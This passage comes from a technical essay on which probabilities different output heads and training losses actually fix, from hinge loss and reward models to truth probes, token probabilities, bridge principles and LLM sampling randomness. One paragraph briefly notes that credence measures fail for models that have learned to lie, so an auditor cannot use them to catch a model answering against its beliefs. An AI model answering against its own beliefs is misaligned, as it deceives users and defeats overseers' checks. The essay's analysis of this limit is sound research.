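and Reid and Williamson show that any other conversion is inconsistent with the loss. For log loss the formula gives the ordinary sigmoid. For the exponential loss $e^{-v}$, common in a method called boosting, it gives $1/(1+e^{-2v})$, so the best score for our patients is about 0.42. An engineer who puts 0.42 through the ordinary sigmoid gets 0.60. The training went well and the score contains the right rate, but the printed number is wrong.

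Even with the right link, the loss fixes the number only on inputs like the training data. The expected loss is an average over the kinds of records that occur in training, so outputs for other kinds don't affect it. Suppose the hospital trained only on adults. Two networks that return the same number for every adult have the same loss, even if one returns 0.7 for a certain child and the other returns 0.2. Their outputs for the child depend on the architecture, the random starting weights and the order of the examples. What the networks learned from adults may carry over sensibly to children, but the objective doesn't require it.

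An identified number can still be wrong. The logistic regression in the previous section had a single best curve but was badly calibrated.

With more than two classes, training fixes only the differences between logits. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. A language model that gives "Yes" a logit of 2 and "No" a logit of 1.15 makes "Yes" about 2.3 times as likely as "No", and so does a model with logits of 12 and 11.15. *On loss functions and regret bounds for multi-category classification* (2020) describes the link function as relating log ratios of probabilities to contrasts between scores.

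A softmax head computes $n$ logits, but $n$ probabilities that add up to 1 have only $n-1$ free values, so the loss does not determine the individual logits. Reid, Williamson and Sun (2012), in *The Convexity and Design of Composite Multiclass Losses*, avoid this problem by using scores with $n-1$ dimensions, which allows the link between scores and probabilities to be invertible. An auditor who compares the raw logit of "Yes" across patients is therefore comparing numbers that the loss does not fix. The auditor can safely compare the probabilities, or the difference between the logits of "Yes" and "No".

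### Heads that fix less than a probability

Some output heads are degenerate, meaning the training objective favors a constant value, drives the value to an extreme, or leaves it undetermined, so the number doesn't express a credence. Many of these heads are still useful for other purposes.

Hinge loss is the standard loss for support vector machines, a widely used family of classifiers. For a score $v$, the loss is $\max(0, 1-v)$ when the patient is ill and $\max(0, 1+v)$ when the patient is healthy. For our patients, the average loss between $-1$ and 1 is $0.7(1-v) + 0.3(1+v) = 1 - 0.4v$, which falls until $v = 1$. Above 1, only the healthy patients contribute and the loss rises again, so the best score is $+1$. *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2007) proves a general result about such losses, which implies that the best hinge score is $+1$ for every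 rate between 0.5 and 1. The score therefore means only "more likely than not", like an output of 1 under absolute error.

Squaring the hinge penalties makes the probability recoverable from the score. The best score becomes $2p-1$, which is 0.4 for our patients, and $(1+v)/2$ converts it back to 0.7. A mixture of the two losses can make only some rates recoverable. In Bartlett and Tewari's example, which is one third squared hinge and two thirds plain hinge, the rate can be recovered only if it is between 0.25 and 0.75. Our patients get a score of 0.8, which converts back to 0.7, but every patient with a rate above 0.75 gets a score of 1.

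Engineers accept the plain hinge because it produces smaller classifiers. The finished classifier depends only on the training examples called support vectors, and it runs faster when there are few of them. Among patients with a 95% chance of illness, about one in ten training examples become support vectors under the plain hinge, while nearly all do under the squared hinge. Bartlett and Tewari prove that this reduction in support vectors is impossible at any probability that the loss allows us to recover from the classifier's output.

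Real support vector machines, which train on limited data, do return a range of scores. Engineers can turn these scores into good forecasts by passing them through a fitted sigmoid (Platt scaling), the same kind of correction as the clerk's. The probability then comes from that later fit, not from the hinge loss.

Reward models have a different gap. These models score a language model's answers, and developers use the scores in post-training, the stage that follows training on plain text. The usual training data are comparisons in which a person has read two answers to one prompt and picked the better. If $r(x,a)$ is the score of answer $a$ to prompt $x$, the model's probability that the person prefers $a$ to $b$ is

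$\dfrac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}$.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so training fixes the scores up to an added constant, which can be different for every prompt. Suppose the prompt is our patient's record, the answer "probably ill" scores 2.1, and "probably healthy" scores 1.25. The gap of 0.85 means that about 70% of raters would prefer "probably ill". Scores of 102.1 and 101.25 would give the same percentage. A developer can use the scores to rank answers to one prompt, but a score of 2.1 for one patient and 5 for another is no evidence that the second answer is better or more likely to be true. Even the 70% is a probability about raters, and it equals the probability of disease only if raters happen to prefer each diagnosis as often as it is right.

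Contrastive training teaches a model to match things that belong together, such as a picture and its caption. The model scores an input $x$ against one true partner and several decoys, and a softmax over the candidates gives the probability that each is the true one. Adding any function of $x$ to the scores changes all the candidates' scores equally and cancels out. If the decoys are random draws from the whole data set, the best score is

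$s(x,y) = \ln \dfrac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)} + c(x)$,

where $c(x)$ can be anything. The score therefore measures how much more common $y$ is with this input than in general.

This can mislead a doctor even after the offset has cancelled. Suppose 20 in 100 patients are ill overall, but 70 in 100 with our kind of record are. The ratios are then $0.7/0.2 = 3.5$ for "ill" and $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$ for "healthy". A softmax over the two candidates returns $3.5/3.875$, or about 0.90. That is the correct probability that "ill" is the true partner and "healthy" the decoy, but it isn't the patient's chance of illness. The doctor has to multiply each ratio by the overall rate of that outcome to recover 0.7. Some systems also train in the other direction, picking the right input for each partner. This reduces the free function $c(x)$ to a single constant but still leaves out the base rates.

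A head trained only on positive cases has no useful optimum. Suppose the hospital kept only the records of patients who turned out to be ill. The log loss on every record is $-\ln v$, which is lowest at $v = 1$, so training pushes the output toward 1 for everyone. A sigmoid approaches 1 only as its logit grows without bound. The logit rises more and more slowly during training, so whether the output is 0.99 or 0.9999 depends mostly on when the engineer stopped. Log loss is strictly proper, and 1 is the rate of illness in those records, but the output contains no information about how ill patients differ from healthy ones.

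### Contrast-consistent search

Training a truth probe without any labels makes identification much harder. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to find the knowledge in a language model even when its answers are false, and even where people don't know the answers themselves. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

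For each yes/no question, they give the model two texts, one in which the answer is "Yes" and one in which it is "No", and record the activations for both. They subtract the average activation of the "Yes" texts from every "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. The probe then applies a linear function and a sigmoid to get a probability of truth for each text, $p^+$ and $p^-$. It trains on the sum of two penalties:

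- Consistency: $[p^+ - (1-p^-)]^2$, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1.
- Confidence: $\min(p^+, p^-)^2$, which is zero when one of the two texts gets probability 0.

Burns and colleagues added the confidence term because a probe could satisfy the consistency term by returning 0.5 for everything. With both terms, a probe that always returns 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 per question.

For our patient, though, the confidence term also penalises the right answer. A probe that returns 0.7 for "Yes" and 0.3 for "No" is consistent, but the confidence term adds $0.3^2 = 0.09$ to its loss. The term is zero if the probe returns 1 and 0, or 0 and 1. So the loss pushes every output towards an extreme, whether or not the model's internal state is uncertain. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still holds that the output can be interpreted as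 the model's internal estimate of truth. That can't be right if "estimate" means a degree of belief, because the loss penalises intermediate degrees.

The loss doesn't determine which extreme means "true" either. In their tests, Burns and colleagues tried both labellings and kept the more accurate one, which requires knowing the correct answers. They suggest that logical relations between compound sentences could determine the labelling without those answers.

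CCS did well at first, with an average accuracy of 71.2% across five models and ten data sets. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time. When the researchers started the prompt with questions that had been answered wrongly, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 80%. This looked like evidence that the model had knowledge it didn't express.

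*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the loss can't support this interpretation by itself. A probe could track any yes/no property of the question, such as whether the patient was born on an even date. It would return 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text for patients born on even dates, and the reverse for all other patients. Both penalties would be zero for every patient, as they would be for a perfect diagnosis. A second theorem shows that any probe, even an imperfect one, can be transformed into one that encodes an arbitrary property and has the same loss, provided the loss is a symmetrical version that penalises both extremes equally.

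These theorems prove only that such probes exist. A linear probe can detect a property only if the activations contain it in a suitable form, and training might still usually find truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what it does find. They asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, whether movie reviews were positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each question. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In many runs, the probe perfectly separated the questions ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed", but in others that differed only in their random starting weights, it did not.

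They then replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert. CCS tracked Alice's random opinion instead of the review. A patient's record often includes a referring doctor's opinion, so an unsupervised probe on our patient could easily return that doctor's opinion, and we could mistake it for the model's.

Later work has mostly explained and extended this failure. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes with each penalty term alone. On simple comparisons, the confidence term gave 100% accuracy and the consistency term gave 66%. The consistency-only probe's accuracy stayed low even when they used other means to stop it from returning 0.5 for everything, so the confidence term must do more than prevent that. They found that it pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations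 vary a lot. This explains why CCS finds truth when that is the most prominent difference between the texts in a data set, and otherwise finds something else.

They also repeated the training from 30 random starts. Accuracy was 99% every time on statements about cities, but it averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 points, on a data set about whether one sentence follows from another. Anyone can run the same check on a number from an unsupervised probe. If the number changes with the random start, it isn't identified. Schouten and Bloem removed the dependence on the start by solving for the best direction directly. This gives a unique direction, but the method doesn't guarantee that the direction represents truth.

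*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to handle prominent distractions by changing how CCS normalises the activations. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tried this fix in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) and didn't think it changed their conclusions. They tested a range of methods that use no labels or only labels from much easier tasks. When they asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness.

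Canavan and colleagues also mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good measure of belief should give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the opinions. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths, where 50% would mean equal confidence about both. The figure was below 60% for every method without proper labels, including some that separated right from wrong solutions well. Even when the order of the scores was informative within the maths problems, their size was no guide to whether a question had a correct answer.

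### Heads that report uncertainty about their own number

A doctor may want to know whether the 0.7 is based on thousands of similar patients or on ten. Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome and would remain even if the exact rate were known, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the rate. A second-order head is meant to represent both by outputting a distribution over possible rates.

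For yes/no outcomes, the usual choice is a beta distribution. $\text{Beta}(a,b)$ has a mean of $a/(a+b)$ and gets narrower as $a+b$ grows. $\text{Beta}(7,3)$ and $\text{Beta}(70,30)$ both have a mean of 0.7, but their standard deviations are about 0.14 and 0.05. Ideally, the head would return the wider distribution after seeing a few patients and the narrower one after seeing many.

Training on single outcomes can't teach a model how wide its distribution over the probability of illness should be. Each patient is either ill or healthy, and a narrow distribution and a wide one can both give illness an overall probability of 0.7. If the loss scores that overall probability, the two distributions get the same loss on every patient, so training leaves the width undetermined.

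Several proposed methods use another loss, the average score of rates drawn from the head's distribution. With the Brier score, this adds the variance of the distribution to the penalty. On our patients, $\text{Beta}(7,3)$ averages about 0.229, $\text{Beta}(70,30)$ about 0.212, and a spike at exactly 0.7 gets 0.210. So this loss fixes the width of the distribution at zero. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point out that the learner will always report full certainty, regardless of the sample size. A head trained on 10 patients, 7 of them ill, does best by returning the same spike as one trained on 10,000 patients, 7,000 of them ill.

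Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a flat distribution. This stops the collapse, but the spread of the output then depends on the weight of the penalty, not on the amount of data. Suppose the loss is the average log loss plus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) of the output from the flat distribution. If 70% of patients are ill, the output that minimizes the loss is $\text{Beta}(1 + 0.7/\lambda,\ 1 + 0.3/\lambda)$, which is $\text{Beta}(8,4)$ when $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\text{Beta}(71,31)$ when $\lambda = 0.01$. Setting $\lambda$ to one over the number of similar patients would give the same answer as Bayes' theorem with a flat prior, but the developer would need to know in advance how much evidence the network has for each kind of record.

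A more sophisticated loss on single outcomes is unlikely to help. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, conclude that there seems to be no loss that rewards a second-order learner for reporting its beliefs faithfully, as proper scoring rules do for ordinary probabilities. Suppose one forecaster's belief about the rate of illness is $\text{Beta}(7,3)$ and another's is $\text{Beta}(70,30)$. Both give the next patient a 0.7 probability of being ill, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. No loss can therefore make the wider report, $\text{Beta}(7,3)$, strictly better for the first forecaster and the narrower one, $\text{Beta}(70,30)$, strictly better for the second.

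The mean of a second-order head can still be a good forecast. The width of its distribution may also help flag unusual patients, if someone has checked that it does, but the training loss gives no reason to read that width as the model's uncertainty about its forecast.

### Predicting outcomes in pairs

The argument against second-order heads assumes that the loss is computed on one outcome at a time. In 2024, Johnson and colleagues proposed training models on pairs of outcomes for the same input, which removes that assumption.

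Suppose a model takes a genetic variant as input and predicts whether its carriers get a disease. In one case, the model has learned that the variant gives each carrier a 0.7 chance of the disease, independently of the others. The chance that two carriers are both ill is then $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$. In the other case, the variant causes the disease either in all carriers or in none, and the model has not learned which. If 70 in 100 variants that look like this one are harmful, the chance that both carriers are ill is 0.7. A model that predicts one carrier at a time returns 0.7 in both cases.

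| | Both ill | One ill, one healthy | Both healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known 70% chance | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Unknown fixed fact | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |

A softmax head with a strictly proper loss over these outcomes identifies the difference. The chance that both are ill equals the square of the mean rate plus the variance of the rate, so subtracting the squared mean, 0.49, from the model's output for that chance gives the variance. The variance is 0 for the known chance and 0.21 for the fixed fact. The chance that both are ill is 0.509 under $\text{Beta}(7,3)$ and 0.492 under $\text{Beta}(70,30)$, two distributions that no single outcome could separate.

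The difference also shows up when the model is given the first carrier's outcome before it predicts the second's. If the 70% is a known chance, the first carrier's illness is irrelevant and the prediction stays at 0.7. If the 70% reflects uncertainty about a fixed fact, the first carrier's illness resolves it and the prediction jumps to 1.

The method needs data with two independent outcomes for the same input, which is often hard to get. A hospital can't diagnose one patient twice and count the results as independent, because the patient either has the disease or doesn't. It can pair patients with matching records, but only if nothing in the network's input tells them apart. Pair probabilities also don't show that a model has beliefs, since a clerk could add a column for pairs to the printed table on the hospital wall.

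### What each head identifies

The table lists what training can fix with each head, assuming a flexible model, enough data and inputs like those in training.

| Head and training | Best output for the 70-in-100 patients | What training fixes | What the number is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, log loss | 0.7 | The rate of illness | A forecast |
| Softmax, log loss | 0.7 and 0.3 | Probabilities and differences between logits | A forecast, but not from a single raw logit |
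| Hinge loss | +1 | Whether the rate is above 0.5 | A yes/no decision |
| Reward model, pairwise preferences | Two scores whose gap reflects raters' preferences | Differences between answers to one prompt | Ranking answers to that prompt |
| Contrastive score | $\ln 3.5$ for "ill" and $\ln 0.375$ for "healthy", plus a free offset | How far each rate departs from the overall rate | Ranking candidates, or a forecast once the base rates are put back |
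| Positive cases only, log loss | 1 | Nothing about the rate | Nothing until healthy cases are added |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0 or 1 | Neither which property the probe tracks nor which end means "true" | A candidate direction to test against known answers |
| Second-order head, single outcomes | Mean of 0.7, with a width that is free, zero or set by the developer | The mean | A forecast from the mean |
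| Pair prediction | Both ill: 0.49 if the rate is known, more if it isn't | The mean and the variance of the rate | A forecast, and a measure of how firm it is |

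## Separate the probability of a text from the probability of a fact

A language model's softmax head outputs a probability for each possible next token. Log loss is lowest on average when each of these equals the true probability that the token comes next in a text like those in the training data. The loss does not depend on whether the text is correct.

Suppose the training data includes many case reports about patients with our kind of record, and each ends with the question "Does the patient have the disease?" and an answer. The model minimizes its loss by giving "Yes" a probability equal to the share of these reports that answer "Yes". If doctors write up every patient and record the right diagnosis, that share is 0.7. If they write up ill patients three times as often as healthy ones, because illness makes a more interesting report, the share is $2.1/2.4$, or about 0.88. A model that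 returns 0.88 is then calibrated on text, but a doctor who uses that number as the patient's probability of disease overestimates it, because that probability is still 0.7.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) states that a token probability of 0.7 is an estimated token frequency, and that calibration on tokens entails nothing about truth. Several continuations of a text can be correct at once, so a good model must divide its probability among them even when the facts aren't in doubt. It may also give a high probability to a false sentence that people often write. The probability of a text often correlates with the probability of the fact it states, since most of what people write about, say, the capital of France is true. But the training loss doesn't guarantee this, and there is much less reason to expect it for a question like our patient's.

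### Three probabilities for one coin

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, distinguish three distributions that researchers often treat as one. Their example is a coin that favours heads. Let its chance of heads be 0.7.

The text distribution is what people write about such a coin. They may write "heads" more often than the coin lands heads, because writers have habits. Wagner and Abend mention earlier work in which language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because people who write about yellow bananas rarely state the colour.

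The answer distribution describes what a good answerer would say when asked for a prediction. A good answerer would always say heads, which is right 70% of the time. Saying heads in 70% of cases and tails in the rest would be right only $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$ of the time. So the best answer distribution gives heads a probability of 1.

The event distribution is how often the coin lands each way, which is 0.7 for heads. The doctor wants this kind of distribution for her patient.

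| Distribution | Heads for this coin | Training that suits it | Prompt that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | However often people write it, perhaps 0.8 | Prediction of ordinary text | An unfinished sentence, such as "The coin landed on" |
| Answer | 1 | Training on example answers or by reward | A question, with or without worked examples before it |
| Event | 0.7 | Training on example answers or by reward | A request to write out the probability |

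Predicting text can also yield the distribution of events if the training texts are faithful reports by people who saw the outcomes. Wagner and Abend think this condition rarely holds outside toy settings.

A strictly proper loss does not guarantee that the probability of a text matches the probability of the fact it states. Suppose a hundred competent doctors each have to guess whether a patient like ours, who has a 70% chance of being ill, is ill. All of them will write "Yes", so the best next-token probability for "Yes" after such a request is 1. The patients and the loss are the same as in the case reports, but the texts are guesses instead of diagnoses. For the probability of "Yes" to be 0.7, the doctors would have to estimate the risk correctly and then choose their answers at random, writing "Yes" 70% of the time, which no sensible doctor would do.

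Small changes in a prompt can therefore change which distribution a researcher measures. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often that word comes next in text. If the researcher instead quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to follow, a model that answers well should give the most common one a probability close to 1. Wagner and Abend criticise earlier researchers for expecting the two probabilities to agree and counting the gap as a fault in the model.

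Wagner and Abend explain much of the overconfidence reported in the literature in the same way. If a model gives its best guess a probability of 1 and the guess is right 70% of the time, a standard test gives a calibration error of 0.3. They call comparing these two numbers a category error, because nobody should have expected them to match. The explanation is plausible, but overconfidence is weak evidence for it, since a model with badly mistaken estimates would look overconfident too. Even if the explanation is right, the doctor will be wrong for 30 in 100 patients if she takes the 1 as a forecast.

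The share of people who believe a claim is not the probability that the claim is true. Wagner and Abend use the example of a survey in which 80% of American adults thought the Earth was round, 10% thought it was flat and 10% weren't sure. A model that matched these shares would represent public opinion accurately, but it would assert that the Earth is flat in a tenth of its conversations on the subject.

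### Asking for the probability itself

Wagner and Abend recommend second-order prediction, their term for asking the model to write the probability in its answer. This removes the conflict between giving the best answer and reporting the uncertainty. If the question is "What is the chance of heads?" and the best answer is "0.7", a model can give that text a token probability of 1 and still report the chance correctly. Developers can also improve such reports with ordinary post-training, whereas they would have to change the training data or the loss to correct token probabilities for a tendency to write "heads".

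The conference abstract of *Position: Express Your Doubts* overstates the case when it calls this "the only theoretically sound method". Suppose the hospital further trains a language model, with log loss, on thousands of patients' records, each followed by "Yes" or "No" according to the confirmed diagnosis. These texts faithfully report observed facts, so the probability of "Yes" now estimates the rate of illness, as a classifier's output would. The full paper makes an exception for dedicated training of a separate probability estimator.

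Researchers still use both methods, sometimes within one study. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a model plays the answerer in a game of Twenty Questions. Given an entity and a yes/no question, it must provide a probability for each answer. The researchers ask reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, to state the two probabilities. They require other models to answer only "Yes" or "No" and read the token probabilities. The calculation uses both results in the same way. But if an entity only roughly fits a question, a good answerer might report 0.7 and 0.3 when asked for numbers, yet say "Yes" every time when forced to choose. A difference between the two groups of models could therefore come from how the researchers obtained the probabilities.

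Smolin and Wilder provide some evidence for asking a model directly for a probability. In the best models they tested, the probability a model stated when asked once retained over 90% of the predictive power of the degree of belief they had inferred from many answers. In weak models it retained much less. They were predicting the model's other answers, which could all reflect the same wrong probability, so the result supports the credence claim more than the forecast claim.

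A written "70%" is also made of tokens, and a model may write it because people write "70%" in similar places. Wagner and Abend accept that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but they attribute this to the model's knowledge or reasoning, not to the aim of the method. This is a fair defence of the method in principle, but the doctor still has to check the numbers from the model she uses.

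### From tokens to propositions

Sometimes token probabilities are the only evidence available. A credence applies to a proposition, such as that the patient is ill, but the model's output layer assigns probabilities only to tokens. Keeling and Street therefore look for a bridge principle, a rule for matching credences to token probabilities.

Suppose the doctor asks a model whether our patient has the disease, and the next token has these probabilities:

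| Kind of token | Probabilities | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-type | "Yes" 0.41, "yes" 0.09, "Absolutely" 0.06 | 0.56 |
| No-type | "No" 0.21, "no" 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Other | Everything else in the vocabulary | 0.20 |

The simplest principle takes the probability of "Yes", 0.41, as the credence. This is arbitrary, because "Absolutely" affirms the same proposition. Keeling and Street's additive bridge principle counts every token that means yes:

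$cr(X) = \sum_{t \in \text{Yes}} p(t \mid s_X)$,

where $s_X$ is the prompt that asks about the proposition $X$, and the sum runs over "Yes" and its equivalents. For our patient it gives 0.56. Applied to the no-type tokens, the same rule gives 0.24 for the patient being healthy. Together these make only 0.80, because the model also gives some probability to words like "triangle" that neither affirm nor deny anything.

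Dividing by the total for both types solves that problem. The normalised principle gives $0.56/(0.56+0.24) = 0.70$, which happens to be correct for this patient.

Keeling and Street reject this version as well. It keeps yes-type and no-type tokens because they express attitudes to the proposition, but "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure" also express such attitudes. Suppose "Probably" accounts for 0.12 of the remaining 0.20. If the analyst ignores it, the credence is 0.70. If she counts it as a yes, the credence is $0.68/0.92$, or 0.74, and if she counts it as three quarters of a yes, it is 0.71. She has no obvious way to combine the probability of the word with the confidence that the word expresses. The differences are small here but would be large for a model that hedged most of its answers. The probabilities also change when the doctor rewords the question, and no bridge principle specifies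 which wording is right.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, are more optimistic. Their Minimal Assent Connection defines a model's credence in $p$ as

$cr(p) = \dfrac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$,

where $as(p)$ is the total probability of all the ways of assenting after the question "Is it the case that $p$?", and $ds(p)$ is the total for all the ways of dissenting. This is the normalised principle extended to whole phrases, such as "I couldn't agree more". For our patient it gives 0.70 if the tokens in the table are the only ways to assent or dissent.

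Hofweber and colleagues prefer this to instructing the model to answer only "yes" or "no", because the instruction would change the text the model is continuing. For practical work, they allow an approximation that uses just those two words. With the table's probabilities for "Yes" and "No", that would be $0.41/0.62$, or 0.66. The accuracy of the approximation has to be tested for each model.

The formula excludes hedged answers by design. A speaker should say "I'm certain" only if her credence is very high, and researchers would like to test whether models' hedges match their credences. If the hedges helped to define the credence, the test would be partly circular. That is a good reason to measure the two separately, but it doesn't fully answer Keeling and Street. Suppose a model gives "Probably" a probability of 0.90, "Yes" 0.09 and "No" 0.01. The formula divides the probability of "Yes"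 by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", which is only 0.10, and returns a credence of 0.90. The model's usual answer, "Probably", suggests a lower credence.

A deeper difficulty is that some models may have no beliefs to measure. Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that language models represent the world, and ask whether any of these representations are beliefs. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas a medical student who imagines, as an exercise, that a healthy patient is ill has made no mistake. Training on text selects a model's internal states only for how well they help to predict text, and an inaccurate but simple picture of the world might predict text very well. So a base model, one that has only learned to predict text, may have no beliefs, though a critic could raise Herrmann and Levinstein's point about evolution here too.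 Post-training that rewards truthful answers can make truth part of what the internal states are for, and then some of them may count as beliefs.

For a base model, the formula's ratio estimates how often writers assent, and on Hofweber and colleagues' own account there may be no belief behind it. Belief is more plausible for a model that has learned to give truthful answers, but Wagner and Abend expect such a model's token probabilities to move towards the best answer. The ratio should then be near 1 for anything that the model treats as more likely than not. In practice it may stay well below 1, because developers usually penalise large departures from the base model's probabilities. It would then be a mixture of the text and answer distributions, neither of which is a credence in $p$.

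The proposal also covers only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief. They assume that a model's answers express what it believes, and they say the proposal won't work for models that have learned to lie. An auditor can't use the formula to catch a model answering against its own beliefs, because she would be comparing the model's answers with the probabilities of those same answers.

### Temperature and repeated sampling

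Token probabilities also depend on a setting that the user controls. The software divides every logit by a number called the temperature, $T$, before it applies the softmax formula:

$p_k = \dfrac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$.

Suppose "Yes" and "No" are the only candidates, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at $T = 1$. Their odds are 7 to 3, and a temperature of $T$ raises both sides to the power $1/T$. At $T = 0.5$ the odds are 49 to 9, so "Yes" gets about 0.85. At $T = 2$ they are $\sqrt{7}$ to $\sqrt{3}$, so "Yes" gets about 0.60. Very low temperatures push the probability of "Yes" towards 1, and very high ones push it towards 0.5.

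If the model has a credence about the patient, that credence should depend on the model's parameters and the record, and changing the temperature changes neither. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature the developers used in training, typically 1, isn't arbitrary. This seems right, because the training loss was computed from the probabilities at that temperature and no others, but even at $T = 1$ the number is still the probability of a text. An engineer might find that $T = 2$ gives better forecasts on held-out patients. Like the clerk's correction of the young doctor's numbers, that would improve the forecast without measuring a credence.

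The method for picking tokens can distort the results too. Top-$p$ sampling picks only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. If "Yes" has probability 0.7 and the threshold is 0.6, the set contains only "Yes", so the model answers "Yes" every time. Top-$k$ sampling picks only from the $k$ most likely tokens, so $k = 1$ has the same effect. Keeling and Street recommend top-$p$ sampling with a threshold of 1, which excludes no tokens.

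With these neutral settings, asking a question with a one-word answer many times gives no information beyond the token probability, because the share of yes answers converges on that probability. If it is 0.7, the doctor who asks 100 times will usually get between 61 and 79 yeses, which is a less precise measurement of the same number. Repeated asking is useful when a company hides its model's token probabilities.

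If a model reasons before answering and concludes in favour of the disease, the probability of "Yes" may then be close to 1, whatever it was at the start. For this reason, *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) avoids measuring token probabilities after such reasoning. Repeated runs do add information here, because each can take a different line of reasoning. The share of yeses then measures how often the model's reasoning leads to a yes.

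The share of samples that give an answer may not be the model's credence in that answer. If researchers ask a model 100 times who directed *Fight Club* and get "Fincher" 40 times, "Coppola" 35 times and "Tarantino" 25 times, they may infer that the model is about 40% confident in Fincher. Keeling and Street reply that nobody has described a mechanism that would make the frequencies track the credence. People have no such mechanism for yes/no answers. A doctor who is 70% sure of a diagnosis would give it as her best guess all 100 times she was asked.

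Asking a model for a number repeatedly makes more sense. Any single report depends partly on chance, but if the model writes "95%" most often and nearly always stays between 93% and 97%, a credence of about 0.95 would be a natural explanation. A person with that credence might also give slightly different numbers each time.

### Coins and dice

Games of chance make a good test because the event distribution is well known. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts, such as "Flip a coin" and "Pick a Shakespeare play", and told them to respond only with the result. A second version of each prompt stated the intended distribution with words like "fair" or "uniformly at random". They ran each version five times on each model and recorded the token probabilities.

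Every answer was a possible outcome, so neither model rolled a 7 on a six-sided die. But the token probabilities never matched the theoretical ones. These are the average probabilities of the models' chosen answers under the explicit prompts:

| Scenario | Correct probability | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Die roll | 0.167 | 0.924 | 0.593 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.978 |
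| Playing card | 0.019 | 0.13 | 0.994 |
| Month and day | 0.0027 | 0.028 | 0.6 |

Both models answered "heads" and "4" every time, with or without the word "fair". On dates, GPT-4.1 is only about 0.025 too high, but that is still ten times the correct probability. The explicit wording usually brought GPT-4.1 closer to the right distribution, but it made DeepSeek-Chat more certain of its answer in four of the ten scenarios.

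In separate conversations, both models could explain the correct probabilities, so it would be a mistake to read the 0.999 as GPT-4.1's credence that a fair coin lands heads. The prompt asked for an outcome, and the token probability describes how the model picks one. Many people would also say "heads" if asked to imagine a coin flip, without thinking that coins favour heads. Five runs per prompt is a small sample, but more runs could hardly change the coin result, because the researchers read the probability of "heads" directly.

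Newer models have the same problem. Gu and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked models to choose one of four servers to inspect, and told them to choose each with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. Each model made 1,024 separate choices. If the choices were truly random, an attacker would succeed 75% of the time. An attacker who always targeted the least inspected server would succeed about 97% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

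Gu and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 10 on Qwen3 models, and the samples failed the statistical tests at every setting. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), ten of eleven models had a pass rate of 0% when they had to produce each sample separately.

The models have much more trouble producing randomness than understanding the distribution. Gu and colleagues found that frontier models could turn a random number from outside into a sample from the required distribution. Models also came close to a uniform distribution when the prompt listed all their earlier choices, although they tended to avoid recent ones. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to get the randomness from text the model makes up. With an earlier method of this kind, Qwen3.5-27B kept producing supposedly random strings that began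 with the same eight characters.

When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit from 0 to 9, the base version of Qwen3-8B came closer to a uniform distribution than the post-trained version. The base version gave each digit a probability between 5% and 14%, while the post-trained version, with its reasoning switched off, gave one digit 66% and another 31%. This is consistent with post-training moving a model from the text distribution towards the answer distribution, though one small experiment can't rule out other causes.

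These experiments mean that the doctor can't infer a model's uncertainty from how much its answers vary. A model could have a credence of 0.7 that her patient is ill and still answer "yes" every time, even if it were trying to answer "yes" 70 times in 100.

### Next-word probability and pre-test probability

In medicine, the pre-test probability is the chance that a patient has a disease before they are tested for it. Language models gave poor estimates of this probability in early clinical studies.

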